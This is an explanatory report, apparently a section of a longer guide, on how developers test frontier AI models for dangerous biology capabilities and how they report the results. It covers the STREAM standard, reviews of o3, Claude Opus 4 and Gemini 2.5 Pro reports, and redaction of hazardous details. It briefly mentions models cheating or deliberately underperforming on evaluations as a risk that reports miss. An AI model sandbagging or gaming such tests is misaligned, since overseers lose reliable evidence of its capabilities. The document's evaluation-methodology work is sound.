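A sceptic could argue that none of these tests resembles a real attack closely enough to support a conclusion. The laboratory trial partly supports this objection. Novices who used the models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices who did not, although the models had done very well on written biology tests. Anyone who had predicted the result from those tests would have expected far more uplift. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells more easily by watching than by reading.

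The objection is stronger against rule-in claims than against rule-out claims. An easy test can support a rule-out claim without resembling an attack, as long as it measures something the attacker would need from the model. If a model can't explain on paper why a cell culture died, it is unlikely to help a novice rescue one. But a high score on the same test doesn't show whether the novice could follow the model's advice.

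Several imperfect tests together can also narrow the possibilities more than any one of them alone. Given Mythos 5's score on the virology questions and the repeated complaints about its ideas and judgment, it is implausible either that the model lacks specialist knowledge or that it could replace a whole team of leading scientists. Ruling out both extremes is useful to a developer, even though many levels of danger lie between them.

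Adding tests helps only if they don't all share the same weakness. In the earlier example, failing one easy test lowered the chance that the model was dangerous from 30% to 2%. Failing a second, independent easy test would lower it to about 0.1%. But if both tests used the tool that breaks one time in five, and any break affected both, the chance of danger would be 21% after two failures, higher than the 15% after one, because two failures on easy tests are more likely to come from a broken tool than from a weak model. A developer that wants to rule out a capability should therefore combine tests with different formats, harnesses and graders.

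## Reporting standards and what published reports disclose

Outsiders can check a conclusion only if the developer's report explains how the tests worked. CONSORT, a reporting standard for clinical trials, lists what a write-up must include. The closest equivalent for dangerous-capability evaluations is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its first version covers chemistry and biology benchmarks.

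### What STREAM asks for

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | What the report must explain |
|---|---:|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, what scores would rule the capability in or out, and a sample item |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of items, the source of the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how reliably |
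| Model elicitation | 3 | The versions tested, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and budget |
| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who took the test and how they did, or why nobody took it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, and disagreements |

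No evaluation has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Three apply only to human graders and three only to autograders. A test with a human baseline has three baseline criteria to meet, and a test without one has two. A test with written answers, one kind of grader and a human baseline therefore has to meet 23 criteria.

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and further requirements for a full point. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a standard error or a labelled confidence interval, and a full point also requires the number of runs. A report that gives the number of runs but no measure of uncertainty scores zero on this criterion. McCaslin and colleagues think a report allows independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They added the half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

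The last category covers information that companies seldom volunteer. The developer should predict how much better the model might perform within three to six months, as people find new ways to use it. If anyone will be able to download the model, the developer should also forecast 12 to 24 months ahead. It should also say how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed. In one sample write-up, three of eight members of a safety team object to the risk rating. Three outside experts then back the majority by two to one, and the company keeps the rating but adds monitoring.

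STREAM counts only what appears in the report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives experts' scores, a developer gets credit for them only if its own report repeats them. This rule is useful because a reader who looks up a human score elsewhere can easily pick one from a different version of the test, as the virology results showed.

A STREAM score measures the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test or the safety of the model. A developer that never checked its autograder against experts can still earn a full point by briefly explaining why. In STREAM's own sample results, a fictional model scores 52.6% with extra scaffolding, then 63.7% when the evaluators also raise its budget and switch from averaging five runs to taking the best of five. Both changes are disclosed, but readers still can't tell how much of the 11-point gain came from the larger budget.

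None of STREAM's 28 criteria deals specifically with cheating, leaked answers or deliberate underperformance, each of which can change a score more than chance does. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the first version is not sufficient for red-teaming or uplift studies, but they think extending it to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward. To cover long agentic tasks, an extension would at least need criteria for reporting how evaluators handled cheating, what share of runs hit a limit, and how much credit they gave for partial progress.

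### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts independently checked the report against each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three researchers then discussed the ratings and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing them.

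For each criterion, the researchers also recorded the best rating that any test in any report achieved. By that measure, the reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight. But this combines the best parts of three documents. Individual tests did much worse:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---:|
| o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
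| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The companies could improve their reports a lot just by copying one another. On the virology test, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. A company could also copy the better-documented parts of its own report. OpenAI, for example, documented ProtocolQA better than its own long-form questions.

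No report even partly met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of them: a sample question, a detailed account of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The missing samples matter most for private tests. Readers of Anthropic's report couldn't tell whether its 33 private questions about biological weapons asked for facts or for plans, which one redacted question would have shown.

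The companies had already partly specified what evidence would have changed the conclusion. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for internal use, and Anthropic published a threshold for each test. Reed and colleagues wanted the companies to say publicly how they would combine a set of results into a higher or lower risk rating. They did not ask for a binding formula, because a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole.

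All three reports came out before STREAM, so these results don't show how willing the companies were to follow it. The researchers had also helped write the standard, so they were judging the reports against their own preferences. However, they chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or too little about biology and chemistry for a useful comparison.

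Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and some newer reports support that. Anthropic's rule was to place Claude Mythos 5 in CB-1 unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary, which comes close to stating what would have changed its mind. Its judgment about Claude Fable 5.1 and CB-2 was less informative. On its own, the phrase "with some uncertainty" would earn only half a point under STREAM, because a full point requires the developer to summarise the uncertainty and explain how it dealt with it.

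### A survey of 102,000 results

Evaluations of other capabilities are also poorly reported. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. They looked for a few settings needed to repeat a test, such as the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For agentic benchmarks, every combination lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

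The survey had results from both the developer and an independent party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The independent results included an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' results included none.

The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for, equivalent to three fields out of 28. This figure probably understates what evaluators have disclosed and is better evidence of what readers can easily find. Much of the documentation came from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. A developer may also have reported a setting in a PDF that was never added to the database.

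The survey also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers can rarely compare two sources. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of those their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. On a 50-item test, for example, a difference of three questions is 6 percentage points. Without the evaluation settings, readers can't tell whether a gap is due to chance or a difference in method.

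In the public record that Ghosh and colleagues studied, independent results were more common for safety benchmarks than for agentic ones. But many tests of dangerous capabilities are private, so outsiders can't run them unless the developer or the test's owner agrees.

### Which rules are binding

Most guidance on reporting is voluntary. Wei and colleagues' checklist for human baselines and OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators each cover part of the process. In January 2026, the American testing body CAISSI, then called CAISI, released a broader draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and asked for comments on which are already established among evaluators and which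 are only emerging.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. It recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure before they start and state the purpose in their report. If they adjust the prompts or the grading rubric along the way, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers could then see whether the evaluators stopped adjusting as soon as they got a score they liked. But the guidance doesn't cover the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow all of it without saying what a score implies about danger.

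AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is also voluntary. It focuses more on the conditions under which outside evaluators work, such as their independence and access to models, than on the details of individual scores.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can obtain the same result). Companies that sign give their full model reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

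California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't prescribe technical details such as the number of items or a confidence interval, so a developer could probably comply with a summary that would score badly under STREAM.

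### Hazardous details

Some details are dangerous to publish. A full transcript of a model solving a problem in virus production could help an attacker solve the same problem, and a list of successful jailbreaks could help people get past the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum has therefore proposed tiers of disclosure, so that the public can receive less detail than government evaluators.

Redaction can solve much of the problem. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented question about modifying a pathogen, with the names of the pathogen and the trait removed. Readers can still see that the model had to identify genetic targets, write laboratory procedures, cover safety and explain how to verify the result. In the example, the developer also states that the question was about average in difficulty for the test. Publishing one question also does little to contaminate a 50-question test.

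If redaction would remove everything useful, the developer can show the material to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then publishes a statement about it. STREAM gives credit for this only if the report confirms which information the developer shared. California's law also allows redactions, including to protect trade secrets and public safety. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

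An attestation should state who reviewed the evaluation, what they examined, how long they spent and what they found. "An institute reviewed our biology tests" could mean that someone skimmed a slide deck. A more useful statement would say that two virologists from the institute spent three days reading all 50 questions and the prompts, and found four faulty answer keys. The institute should also be free to publish criticism, because a developer that can veto statements will publish only favourable ones.

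Most details readers need aren't hazardous. No attacker benefits from learning that a test had 50 questions, that the model refused ten of them, or that the graders had doctorates. A developer that withholds its questions for good reasons should still publish such details.

### Burden, box-ticking and secrecy

Companies produce model reports in a hurry, and the list of criteria is long. A report on six tests would need 113 separate answers, because five of the 23 criteria apply once to the whole report and the other 18 apply to each test. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many answers take only a few sentences, that several tests can share one description of the model and its tools, and that an outside firm that built a test can describe it. They also provide a three-page template. Their reply is convincing for facts that a careful team already has, but less so for forecasts of future performance,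 which take real work to make well.

Ghosh and colleagues doubt that people will fill in another form, because earlier documentation checklists have not been widely adopted. Their software collects information from existing sources instead. This removes most of the work of documentation but can't recover details that nobody recorded, so evaluation software should automatically save the settings of every run.

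Checklists can also encourage box-ticking. STREAM is meant to prevent this by using specific questions, such as whether someone independent reviewed the answer key, instead of vague ones about how the developer built the test. A single total would still be misleading, because a report could meet 22 of 23 criteria but leave out which safeguards were active during the test, and that omission alone could make the model's score impossible to interpret. Some requirements apply only "where applicable", and an outsider often can't tell when a developer has ignored one that applies. Reviewers should publish the list of unmet criteria and explain which ones affect the conclusion.

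Developers can fairly withhold some elicitation methods as commercial secrets, since a prompt or harness that took months to develop may be valuable to rivals. An independent party can still check these methods in confidence. But secrecy doesn't justify omitting the token budget or the number of attempts, which reveal little about how a harness works and can change a score by many points.

### A model write-up

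Suppose a developer has run a 50-question laboratory troubleshooting test and publishes this sentence:

> The model scored 56% on a laboratory troubleshooting test, which suggests that it would not give novices meaningful help.

A fair write-up of the same test could read as follows:

> This test measures whether the model can help a science graduate diagnose failed virus experiments. It does not cover obtaining materials or hands-on skill. It has 50 private short-answer questions, each about a different experiment, and the appendix shows a typical one, partly redacted. Two virologists wrote the answer key and two others checked it. We tested the released model and a helpful-only version of the same checkpoint. Each answered every question five times at maximum effort, with web search and 200,000 tokens per answer. Doubling the token budget added one point. An autograder marked the answers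 and agreed with blinded virologists on 94 of 100 randomly chosen answers (kappa 0.87). The helpful-only version scored 64% (95% confidence interval 52–76%, treating the questions as a sample). The released model scored 56% because it refused ten questions, which we counted as wrong. In 60 randomly chosen transcripts, we found no cheating, leaked answers or deliberate underperformance. Our previous helpful-only model scored 51% in the same set-up. In March 2026, ten virologists with doctorates averaged 40% (29–51%). They had web search but no AI, up to eight hours, and $150 an hour plus bonuses for correct answers. Before testing, we told an independent institute that we would rule out the capability only if the model's whole interval fell below 40%. Because it did not, we treat the capability as present and are keeping our strictest biology filters. Staff had ten days to consider the results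 before release, and one of six thought the test too easy to justify the filters.

Both versions report the 56% score accurately. In the short version, it looks like a measure of the model's knowledge and supports a reassuring conclusion. The longer version shows that refusals lowered the score, that the underlying model scored higher than the average virologist, and that the developer could not rule out the capability under its own criterion.

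The long version still leaves out the prompts, the harness and the autograder's instructions. The developer could publish those in the appendix or, if they are too sensitive, show them to the institute along with the 50 questions.
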